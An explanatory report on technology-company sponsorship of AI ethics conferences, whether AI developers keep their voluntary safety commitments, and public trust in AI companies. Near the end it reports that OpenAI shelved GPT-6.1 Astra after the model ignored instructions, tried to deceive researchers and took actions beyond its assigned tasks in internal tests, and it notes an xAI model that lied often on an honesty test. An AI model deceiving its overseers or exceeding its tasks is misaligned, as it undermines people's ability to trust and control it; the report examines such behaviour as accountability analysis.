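| | 2022 as it happened | Without sponsors | Without sponsors or the ACM's gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $775,000 | $410,000 | $187,000 |
| After essential costs of $386,500 | $388,500 left | $23,500 left | $199,500 short |
| After all costs of $786,500 | $11,500 short | $376,500 short | $599,500 short |

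The ACM's gift would have been just enough to fund a minimal conference through 2022. After the gift expired, the organisers would have had to roughly double the fees to run the conference without sponsors.

Without sponsorship, attendees would also have lost most of the extras. FAccT spent $190,000 on travel support and accessibility grants and another $80,000 on a diversity scholars' programme and a community keynote. Together these cost almost three quarters as much as the sponsors gave. Fewer students, campaigners and researchers from poorer countries could have come without the grants, while large companies could still have paid for their own staff. Refusing sponsorship might therefore have increased the share of attendees who worked for large companies.

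Barocas and Hildebrandt say other computer science conferences rely on companies even more. They drew on work by Klaudia Jaźwińska, who used the websites of the field's top 25 conferences to list their sponsors from 2019 to 2021. In Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, Jaźwińska reports that the ten organisations that sponsored the largest number of different conferences included Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and DeepMind, but no nonprofits or government science agencies. The US National Science Foundation sponsored five of the conferences, typically giving $15,000 to $25,000 each time.

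These data show who the sponsors are, but not how much of a conference they pay for. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich commented on the post that every conference he had been involved with covered its core costs from registration fees and used company money for things it could do without, such as student travel grants. FAccT was less financially secure in 2022, and Barocas and Hildebrandt recommended that its organisers budget in future on the assumption that fees must cover the essentials.

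### Six ways a sponsor could do harm

Barocas and Hildebrandt identify six risks, and say that all of them apply to foundations as well as companies.

| Risk | How it could happen | Main safeguards in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Distorting the research agenda | Researchers choose questions, or frame problems, in ways that suit sponsors | Sponsors have no say over the programme and cannot decide how FAccT spends their money |
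| Compromising research integrity | Researchers hold back unwelcome findings or soften them | Authors and peer reviewers do not know each other's names, and authors disclose their funding |
| Conferring legitimacy | The public thinks better of a company because the conference seems to approve of it | Committee members can object to a sponsor, and FAccT disclaims any endorsement |
| Dissuading participation | People stay away because attending would seem to endorse the sponsor | The same two measures, and early publication of sponsors' names |
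| Steering careers | Sponsors get a head start in recruiting attendees | FAccT allows no job fairs or company parties, and offers attendees' details to other employers too |
| Vulnerability to coercion | Organisers who need the money find it hard to refuse a sponsor's demands | No sponsor gives more than a fifth of the sponsorship |

The safeguards against the first two risks stop a sponsor from picking papers. They do little when a researcher avoids a subject because a future funder might dislike it, since the researcher never submits a paper on it for review.

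Nobody in this debate has measured how often that happens. Dietterich objected that Jaźwińska's post contained no evidence that companies control what academics study. He suggested that academics might instead be setting the companies' agendas, because companies had hired so many professors. He also thought universities and companies agreed on most technical goals, such as making systems more secure, except in research on who gains and loses power from AI, where he thought academics had to act as a counterweight to industry. FAccT publishes a lot of that research, so his reassurance applies less to FAccT than to most conferences.

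A company can gain influence over a conference through the people who run it as well as through money. Microsoft supplied 1.4% of FAccT's sponsorship in 2022, but seven of the 72 steering committee members had ties to the company. In all, 18 members had ties to companies that often sponsor conferences. Barocas worked for Microsoft Research and was, according to the review, "himself conflicted". He and Hildebrandt proposed limiting the committee to two members from any one organisation. They also wanted members to publish their funding and abstain from votes on their own employers and those employers' direct competitors.

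The proposed cap of 20% was meant to make it easier for organisers to say no to a sponsor. The change would have been small, because a fifth of the 2022 sponsorship was $73,000 and each of the four largest sponsors gave only $2,000 more than that. Losing one of them would have cost FAccT a little under a tenth of its total income, a serious loss but one it could have survived. Losing technology companies as a group would have cost far more, and a cap on each sponsor doesn't prevent dependence on the group, because five companies giving 20% each could supply all the money. Barocas and Hildebrandt therefore also proposed quotas for each type of funder. Ideally, they wrote, industry would give less than all the other sources together, though they doubted FAccT could achieve this.

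### Reasons to take the money anyway

Even so, Barocas and Hildebrandt saw several reasons to accept money from companies with a conflict of interest. A company may pay closer attention to research at a conference it sponsors, and some research on its products will have little effect unless the company acts on it. They conceded that a company could also decide to sponsor only the conferences that suit it. Charging industry employees higher fees would raise some money too, but companies were laying people off and cutting travel at the time, and cheaper registration for students would not cover their flights.

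Foundations cannot easily replace company sponsors. Many get their money from fortunes their donors made in industry. Those donors often sit on the boards, and the foundations may invest their endowments in the companies a conference wants to avoid. Foundation grants are also scarce, and campaign groups have fewer other sources of money. Barocas and Hildebrandt thought a mostly academic conference, which can get money from companies and governments, should probably not compete for grants with people doing frontline work.

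Barocas and Hildebrandt's most interesting argument is that sponsorship works as a "tax" on the companies that contribute most to the problems FAccT studies and that also benefit from the research. It seems fair for these companies to pay for some of it. Barocas and Hildebrandt would prefer governments to collect the money through real taxes and distribute it through independent, democratically governed funding bodies, but in many countries that happens only to a limited extent.

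The comparison with a tax is partly right. FAccT puts all contributions into a general fund, so a sponsor cannot choose which sessions its money supports, just as a taxpayer cannot choose which school to fund. But unlike a taxpayer, a company can refuse to contribute, or stop if it dislikes the papers too much. It also gets publicity and access to possible recruits in return, so the payment looks more like an ordinary purchase. The sums are also tiny, with all the companies together giving FAccT $260,000 in 2022. One reader of Jaźwińska's post argued that conference sponsorship is negligible beside what technology companies spend on employing researchers. That is a fair reason to worry less about sponsorship, but it also means that the "tax" takes almost nothing from the companies.

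I think the case for accepting company sponsorship is strongest when it pays for people who could not otherwise attend, and weakest when the organisers cannot hold the event without it.

### Whether a disclaimer removes the endorsement

Barocas and Hildebrandt considered four ways of dealing with potential sponsors:

- accept all of them
- accept all of them, but state that this does not imply endorsement
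- accept only some, after judging their values or actions
- accept only some, and still state that this does not imply endorsement

They recommended the last option, in which the conference's chairs would decide whether a sponsor fit FAccT's broad goals, and the steering committee would vote if two or more committee members objected. FAccT would also announce that taking a sponsor's money did not mean endorsing its values or actions.

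Barocas and Hildebrandt decided against detailed criteria for sponsors. Campaigners had called for "rigorous criteria" after a dispute over the data company Palantir's sponsorship of a privacy conference in 2018, but the two knew of no conference that had written any. They expected a detailed rule to exclude some harmless sponsors, miss some bad ones, and draw the committee into legalistic arguments. A company that passed a long list of tests could also advertise the result.

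But the last point applies to any selection, including the one they recommended. They write that accepting a sponsor does not legitimate its behaviour, "while rejecting a sponsor signals that we find their behavior illegitimate". The two halves of that sentence can't both be entirely true. Suppose 12 companies apply, three of which have behaved badly, and the committee rejects two of those three and nobody else. Before the vote, an outsider would put the chance that any one applicant had behaved badly at 25%. After the vote, the chance for an accepted company is 10%. Rejecting some companies therefore makes the accepted ones look better, even with the disclaimer.

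Acceptance as a sponsor is stronger evidence of good conduct when the committee is stricter. Under FAccT's rules, a sponsor is accepted unless a majority votes against it, and there may be no vote if fewer than two members object. Acceptance may therefore mean only that nobody complained, which is weak evidence of good conduct. A disclaimer of endorsement is most believable at a conference that accepts every sponsor, but few ethics researchers would want to attend such a conference.

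A disclaimer also has to reach its intended readers. FAccT's disclaimer is on a web page about sponsorship, while the organisers thank sponsors at the opening and closing sessions and display the largest sponsors' logos at the venue. The review cites no test of whether people who see a logo also notice the disclaimer, or whether it changes their minds if they do. The disclaimer can still help the organisers, because a company that advertised its sponsorship as an endorsement would contradict a published statement.

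### What FAccT adopted and who sponsors it now

The review's recommendations were still awaiting the steering committee's approval in August 2023. FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* now includes the disclaimer, which also appears in the *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* for the 2023 conference. The policy keeps the general fund and the ban on sponsors influencing papers or speakers, but it has no 20% cap and no quota for industry money.

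The policy is looser than before in one respect. The committee used to vote on every new sponsor, but now votes only if at least two members object. FAccT shares its budget, though less openly than Barocas and Hildebrandt wanted. They wanted it published online, with the amount each sponsor gave. The organisers instead present a projected budget at a meeting during the conference and later share the final one on FAccT's Slack, a private messaging service. Attendees can learn a good deal from this, but less of the information reaches the wider public, whose opinion of the sponsors is at stake.

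The policy does list its prices. For $75,000, a sponsor gets thanks from the stage, a logo at the venue and a large one on the website, free registration for up to eight people, and the contact details of attendees who agree to share them. For $10,000, it gets the same thanks, a small logo and one free registration. No package includes a slot in the programme.

Since the review, FAccT has accepted some sponsors it once refused. Microsoft's *FAccT 2024* describes the company as honoured to support that year's conference and lists a Microsoft researcher as programme chair. ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens to Shape the Future* (2025) lists nine sponsors for the 2025 conference. Seven were technology companies (Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and TikTok), and the other two were Schmidt Sciences and a research group called Trustworthy Data Science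 & Security. The committee had rejected Meta three years earlier. FAccT says its sponsorship chairs lead its fundraising and deal with existing and new sponsors.

One of FAccT's 2025 keynote speakers worked for Google DeepMind. The conference's rules forbid sponsors from choosing speakers, and nothing suggests that the company did. But somebody who sees the same company listed as a sponsor and as a speaker's employer has to trust the organisers that the rule was followed. Sponsorship can therefore damage trust in a conference even when the sponsor has changed nothing.

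At the 2025 conference's town hall meeting, the researcher David Gray Widder said that Microsoft and Amazon should not sponsor an AI ethics conference because they were military contractors, supplying cloud computing to the American and Israeli governments. He invited those who agreed to stand. Widder said on the podcast Computer Says Maybe that a friend had told him about half the room stood, while a member of the podcast's team who was there put it at 90%.

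Neither figure shows how many people opposed the sponsors. Widder had asked some people beforehand to stand, and others may have joined in because their neighbours did. He later described the question as whether FAccT should think more about the role of military contractors, which is much easier to agree with than refusing their money. Still, the response suggests that many attendees were uneasy about the sponsors and came anyway. The figures also leave out anyone who was uneasy enough to stay at home.

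### What other conferences sell and disclose

Some conferences have offered sponsors far more than FAccT does. Jaźwińska found that a company giving $50,000 or more to the 2021 Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems would have received 34 benefits. Across the conferences she studied, top sponsors could get private meeting rooms, help with publicity, and the chance to sponsor prizes or student grants. Students who win a prize in a company's name have more reason to feel obliged to that company than people who only see its logo at the event.

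Outsiders often cannot tell how much a sponsor paid. Some conferences list only sponsors' names, and others use labels such as "Platinum", which mean different amounts at different events. A Platinum sponsor of one database conference in 2021 might have given from $16,000 to $31,999. Barocas and Hildebrandt found no sponsorship policy for several large conferences, including the International Conference on Machine Learning. NeurIPS, the most popular annual machine learning conference, does have published guidelines. In 2021 its organisers told VentureBeat that they would revise their policy after questions about Huawei, a sponsor that had reportedly built a system to detect Uighur Muslims for the Chinese authorities.

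The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs some of the main conferences on language technology, adapted its rules from FAccT's. It bars sponsors from any say over papers, speakers or prizes. Its top sponsors in 2026 were Bloomberg, Capital One and Alibaba Cloud, with Meta, Apple, Oracle and Baidu among those in the next tier. The organisers thanked the sponsors and said the conference "could not take place" without their support. If that is literally true, the conference does not meet Dietterich's rule that fees should cover the core costs either.

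A conference can run without sponsorship from technology companies. EAAMO, a smaller ACM event on fairness and access in algorithms, listed only ACM bodies, a University of Pittsburgh group and an academic journal as its 2025 sponsors. But EAAMO's *Become a sponsor* offers top sponsors a reception or lunch "with discussion prompts designed by sponsors", which gives them more influence over discussion than FAccT allows. A conference with no technology companies among its sponsors may therefore still have lax sponsorship rules.

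### The dispute at AI for Good

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, holds an annual summit in Geneva called AI for Good. Governments and companies pay for it. In 2025 Switzerland was co-convener, Microsoft was the top-tier "diamond" sponsor, and South Korean and Japanese ministries were gold sponsors, according to ITU. In its sponsorship brochure for that year, the agency told potential sponsors that the previous summit's audience included people from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Huawei.

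The summit invited Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin who studies AI's harms, to give a keynote on 8 July 2025. In *AI for good, with caveats* (Goudarzi, 2025), Birhane says organisers told her about two hours before the talk that she could not present her slides unchanged. They asked her to remove mentions of Palestine and Israel, replace "genocide" with "war crimes", and cut a slide that accused Meta of illegally downloading data. Birhane made these changes.

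Birhane refused to change one more slide, which called for no AI for war crimes and showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers told her to remove it or to add hundreds of other logos, so that it would not single out those companies. Another speaker who was there suggested she talk to the *New York Times*. Birhane thinks this worried the organisers, who then let her give the talk with the slide in it.

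The ITU said that speakers were free to give their own views on technology's place in society, the news site Coda reported in a note attached to an essay by Birhane. Coda added that the ITU had not denied demanding cuts. The details of the conversation come from Birhane, but the lack of a denial makes it more likely that the organisers did ask for changes.

The organisers may have done so for their sponsors' sake. The Computer Says Maybe podcast episode *Abeba Birhane* describes them as trying to censor mentions of "their Big Tech sponsors". Two of the five companies on the disputed slide supported the summit, Microsoft as its top sponsor and Cisco as a session partner, which gave the organisers a motive to protect them.

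Other evidence points away from the sponsors. The organisers also objected to criticism of Amazon, Google, Palantir and Meta, none of which were on the ITU's list. A UN agency has to keep its member states happy, which could explain the demands about Israel and Palestine, and fear of a lawsuit could explain the demand about Meta. The slide about Meta was removed, but the one naming two of the summit's supporters stayed in. Birhane does not say that any company asked for anything to be cut.

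The overlap between the slide and the list of sponsors shows a possible motive, but it doesn't establish a link. Rules like FAccT's, which forbid sponsors from interfering with speakers, don't cover organisers who censor a speaker to avoid upsetting a sponsor who never complained. Preventing that would require the organisers themselves to promise not to cut a speaker's criticism of the event's sponsors.

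## Do AI companies keep their safety commitments?

AI companies keep many of their safety commitments, but their record is worst on the promises that would hurt their business most. Most have published at least some of the information they promised, and in September 2026 OpenAI shelved a new model that had failed the company's safety tests. Yet four leading developers have weakened their promises to pause if a model becomes too dangerous. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies' own documents, so outsiders can spot a changed promise much more easily than one a company quietly ignores.

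### The 2023 White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether 16 companies had kept their promises to the Biden administration. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording, and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024.

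Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52% in their abstract. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%. The table gives the results for each commitment.

| Commitment | Average score | OpenAI's points |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made sound and images so that people can identify them | 92% | 4 of 4 |
| Report on models' capabilities, limits and risks | 64% | 5 of 7 |
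| Research risks to society, and protect privacy and children | 55% | 3 of 4 |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% | 4 of 4 |
| Have people inside and outside the company attack models to find faults | 35% | 3 of 3 |
| Use AI on society's greatest problems and teach people about it | 35% | 2 of 3 |
| Reward outsiders who report faults | 34% | 2 of 2 |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% | 2 of 3 |

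Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The abstract gives the lower average for this commitment, with 11 companies at zero, while the paper's results give the higher one. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which the researchers did not consider a developer of frontier models. The detailed table gives Palantir full marks by default, but the abstract counts it among the zeros.

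Points given by default also inflate the top row. Companies that make no sound or images, such as Anthropic, got all four points for marking them. Without those four indicators, Anthropic would have 20 of 26 points, or 77%. Palantir got seven of its 14 points in the detailed table by default.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership itself could earn a company up to two of the 30 points, for sharing information, but that explains only about a fifth of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories, which include all six members, already operated in ways that fitted the commitments better.

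### How the researchers scored one promise

One of the White House commitments is that companies will empower their "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse of a product. To get the point, a company had to name such a team in its public documents and indicate there that the team had either adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

Wang and colleagues gave only Google and Inflection the point for trust and safety teams, for building trust and safety checks into the steps before a launch and letting their teams use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI had announced a Safety and Security Committee, but it scored zero because they found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team. Anthropic also scored zero, though it had written that speeding up safety work was a key goal.

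OpenAI may have had people who did this work and had power, but it scored zero because the researchers found no company document that established this. Biddle and colleagues' questions about ethics offices, such as whether the office has ever refused a project, would give a more accurate picture, but a company would have to answer them.

### Why the scores measure disclosure

A company may do more or less than it discloses. It may guard its model weights well and publish nothing about it, partly because the details could help a thief. The companies also never promised to publish evidence, except in the commitment on public reporting. Wang and colleagues accept both points but add that at least one company met each of the indicators on weight security, which suggests that others could disclose more without revealing much that would help a thief.

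A company can also earn a point by describing a practice it doesn't follow, because the researchers used only the companies' own material and left out leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They also gave credit for a good step even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

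The scores cannot show that signing the commitments changed any company's behaviour. For example, every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, but a company trying to sell a model would report that anyway.

Some promises are so vague that it is hard to say what would break them. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and disagreed on 117, almost a quarter. They blamed much of this disagreement on the wording of the commitments. The promises also covered only models more powerful than those that already existed, so a company that built none could score zero without breaking a promise. The average score of 52% therefore does not mean that companies broke 48% of their promises.

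Vague wording also makes it easy for companies to say they have complied. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limits. Wang and colleagues rejected this because they read the commitment as requiring companies to share more than they tell the public. Salesforce claimed credit for paying outsiders who find security faults, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better by keeping a web page that lists each of its commitments beside what it has done about them, so critics at least know where to look.

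### The Seoul commitments and disputes over the rules

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish and follow a safety framework that sets thresholds for severe risks. The signatories included most of the leading American developers as well as Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu.ai of China.

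Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version in August, six months after its deadline. This account comes from Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the work of the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies.

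It is much harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which was produced with guidance from more than 100 experts. It found that 12 companies had published or updated frameworks in 2025, but that outside assessments of compliance were still limited. Most of what outsiders know comes from individual disputes, and Gallagher describes three.

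The clearest apparent breach of a safety commitment involves xAI. In its August 2025 framework, the company ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for writing code. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time.

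In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. Deep in its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

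The third dispute began the same month, when Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations after any "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that Google had done further evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that Deep Think had been running on a new model. If so, the public had used that model for seven days before Google published an evaluation of it.

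Gallagher wants outsiders to write the standards, and the companies would no doubt describe these cases differently. But nobody disputes that the companies released the models, and each defended itself by saying that its rule did not require what critics thought it did. In each case the company decided what its own rule meant. Anthropic wrote this into the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company would resolve unintentional ambiguities in the text by following the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy.

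A company that interprets its own rules can breach them without having to admit it. Counting only admitted breaches could therefore make the industry look better than it is.

### What the AI Safety Index found

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey the institute sent to the companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed.

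According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their rivals do. The reviewers said the changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

According to the index, Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu.ai, still had no published framework. The institute told Mistral, which also signed, to publish a full one. The promise to publish, at least, takes little effort to keep.

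The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, so it is not a neutral observer. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said when the index came out that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff", and its staff write that the index is meant to create "reputational pressure" on the companies. Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns. A panel less worried about losing control of AI might have given higher grades for "existential safety", the category in which no company got more than a D+.

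The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions than the grades do, because anyone can compare an old policy with a new one. The grades are much harder to check because each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute published only the averages. Readers can't tell whether seven reviewers agreed on a C or some gave a B and others a D.

The grades also don't separate bad conduct from failure to answer the survey. Axios reports that the four companies with the lowest scores, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer it. Careless companies may be less willing to answer, but companies that answered could also give reviewers evidence they would not otherwise have seen. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publicly release their model weights, because their customers add their own safety controls.

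A company's grade is weak evidence of whether it keeps its word. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause between the winter 2025 index and the summer 2026 one, and its overall grade was a C+ both times. Its safety framework got a B-, the highest grade of the nine companies, even though the institute told it to reverse the change. The reviewers judged Anthropic's practices against a standard of good conduct, so it could score higher than its rivals even if it did less than it had promised.

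### What Anthropic's policy said before and after

Anthropic's policy change is the easiest to study because the company publishes old versions alongside new ones. The table compares Version 2.2 (May 2025) with Version 3.0 (February 2026).

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | To carry out its own plans whatever rivals do, and to recommend stricter measures to the whole industry |
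| If the safeguards are not ready | Use temporary measures. If those fail, withdraw the model or delete its weights. Pause the training of equally capable models until security is good enough | For the most capable models, delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards |
| If AI could dramatically speed up AI research | Have security that protects the weights against hackers working for states, at the least | Run research projects on security. Protection against such hackers becomes a recommendation to the industry |
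| If a rival is careless | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | No promise to delay |
| Public reporting | Summaries of test results and safeguards when it deploys a model | A report on risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Version 3.0's two conditions for a delay leave a large gap. If Anthropic is roughly level with its rivals and one of them is careless, neither condition holds, so Anthropic has not promised to wait. Competition gives a company the most reason to cut corners in that situation. Both conditions also require strong evidence about what rivals are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions apply.

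But Anthropic's old promise not to go ahead without adequate safeguards was less exact than its reputation suggested. Version 2.2 set out the steps for withdrawing a model or pausing training only for the ASL-3 level of safeguards, which Anthropic switched on in the same month that the version took effect. The company had left the next levels largely undefined and had not yet said what safeguards would be adequate for them.

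The old policy's escape clause was also wider than some critics suggest. It let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival whose conduct posed a serious risk to the world was "on track to imminently pass" a dangerous threshold. Mowshowitz, in his objection, described the clause as applying only after a rival had passed one. So even under the old policy, Anthropic could have passed a threshold first with relaxed safeguards, but only if it judged that a careless rival was close behind.

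Anthropic has kept revising the new text, strengthening it in some places and weakening it in others. In April 2026 it added that it might pause even where neither condition applied, and by July it had changed the wording to "would strongly consider" doing so. It also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults on changes to the policy, the power to request an outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But it now promises to share the full reports with at least 200 employees, whereas it used to share them with all staff who had ordinary security clearance.

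The July revision also clarified the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Anthropic's changelog, the company would not treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would be without them, but the overall pace of progress held steady or slowed. Anthropic says this is because the threshold is meant to catch AI that improves itself at an accelerating rate. That aim is sensible, but people who relied on the threshold in June might have expected Anthropic to act in a case where it now says it would not.

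### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic's main argument for Version 3.0 is that the danger to society depends on every developer. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic writes that the old policy did not account for this because it required the company to limit the risk from its own models regardless of the risk from anyone else's. The company adds that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before ever having to stop because of it.

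The argument is coherent, but it depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, which the policy was supposed to demonstrate. Any developer could make the same argument, and if every company believes it is the responsible one and must therefore stay ahead, none will pause, however dangerous the models become.

Anthropic says it could have avoided the problem by defining the higher levels of safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them. It decided that this would go against the spirit of the policy, and it presents rewriting the policy as the more open choice. That seems fair, because a company misleads people more by keeping a promise it has made meaningless than by withdrawing it.

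Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, has given a different reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying the policy put "an enormous amount of pressure" on the company to conclude that its models did not have dangerous abilities. If a test result would force Anthropic to stop work while its rivals continued, the people running the test would have a strong reason to find the model safe. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result.

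This is the best argument for the change, because a strict rule does little good if it distorts the measurements that trigger it. But instead of weakening the rule, Anthropic could have let someone with nothing to lose from a pause decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

The critics largely agree with Anthropic about the pressure it faces. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard their safety policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors funding expensive training runs would not accept lost profits. Gallagher thinks events have proved them right, and that the old policy failed because it "applied to Anthropic alone". She concludes that people outside the companies should write the standards and check compliance. Anthropic also says it wants governments to act. The critics and Anthropic disagree about what a company should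 do in the meantime, and whether it can ask for binding rules with much authority after loosening its own.

Laws in California and New York require the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But Gallagher notes that Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed document for the California law, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels. The detailed promises remain in the voluntary policy, which the company can change.

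### Whether a promise that can be revised is a commitment

Under both versions of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and Anthropic's board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish each new version with a list of changes. It followed this procedure when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the rewrite did not break the policy's own rules.

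This makes the policy a commitment to a procedure. Anthropic has promised not to depart from its rules secretly, and outsiders have some reason to rely on that promise. Publishing the rules also made Anthropic much easier to criticize, because its critics knew exactly what it had dropped.

The policy is a much weaker commitment to any particular result, because a company is most likely to revise a promise when keeping it becomes expensive. This can mislead people who count kept promises. Suppose a safety promise covers 100 decisions. In 90 of them, the safe choice is cheap and the company would have made it anyway. In the other 10, the safe choice is expensive, and the company revises its promise in 8. It has then done what it first promised 92% of the time, but the promise changed its behaviour in only 2 of the 10 cases where it could have.

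Nobody knows the real proportions for any AI company. Still, the example is a reason to read a high score like OpenAI's 83% with care, because publishing a system card or joining an industry body is much easier than stopping a training run.

A company that wanted people to rely on its promises could make them harder to revise. It could announce changes six months before they took effect, or exempt models already in training from them. In Version 2.2, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect. It announced Version 3.0 on the day the new rules came into force, and those rules let it publish changes on the day they take effect. People who had relied on the promise to pause, including employees who had chosen to work there partly because of it, had no time to object before the company dropped it.

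### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The strongest recent evidence of restraint is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed to meet the company's safety standards (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October but confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release it.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that in OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The *New York Times* also reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release because the model fell short of the company's safety standards (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive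 behavior*).

OpenAI gave up something valuable when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, an ability AI companies compete hard to sell. The cancellation is evidence against the view that safety never affects release dates.

OpenAI may have cancelled the model because it was a bad product. Customers do not want software that ignores instructions and uses their apps without permission, so a company that cared only about sales might have held it back too. The cancellation would be better evidence that OpenAI cared about safety if the fault had endangered other people while leaving customers happy, as an ability to design pathogens might. OpenAI also had other new models to sell. Gangwar notes that it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more the week before.

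It is also unclear whether OpenAI was keeping a promise or using its judgement. The reported faults, deception and disobedience, are not among the three dangers that its 2025 framework tracks. The framework does require safeguards against such behaviour in some very capable models, but the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about when that requirement applies. OpenAI read its rules narrowly in February and released a model, then held one back in September. Outsiders who knew the rules could not have confidently predicted either decision.

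Anthropic is an even clearer example of a company being careful without having promised to be. In April 2026, less than two months after dropping its promise to pause, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking skills. Its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models may be another example of restraint. These decisions don't restore the old promise, but they are evidence against the idea that Anthropic dropped it because it had stopped caring about safety.

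The timing of OpenAI's announcement helped the company, since its president signed the White House accord the next day. That does not prove that OpenAI cancelled the launch for appearances, and it would have had to explain the missing model eventually. A more serious problem is that outsiders hear about restraint mainly when a company or a journalist tells them. They do not know how many other models OpenAI has held back, or how many it has released after a similar result, so one cancelled launch shows that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, but not how often they do.

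## How far the public and customers trust AI companies

Most Americans doubt that AI companies will act responsibly. The nonpartisan Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Because those figures add up to 126%, at least 26% of adults must have had little or no confidence in either.

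### What the main American polls found

Other polls also found low trust, though each asked about something slightly different. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers trust in businesses that use AI, which include banks and shops as well as AI developers. Gallup ran the survey with Bentley University, whose *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) gives the exact question. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), a comparison of American polls, reports that the survey went to 3,270 adults in May.

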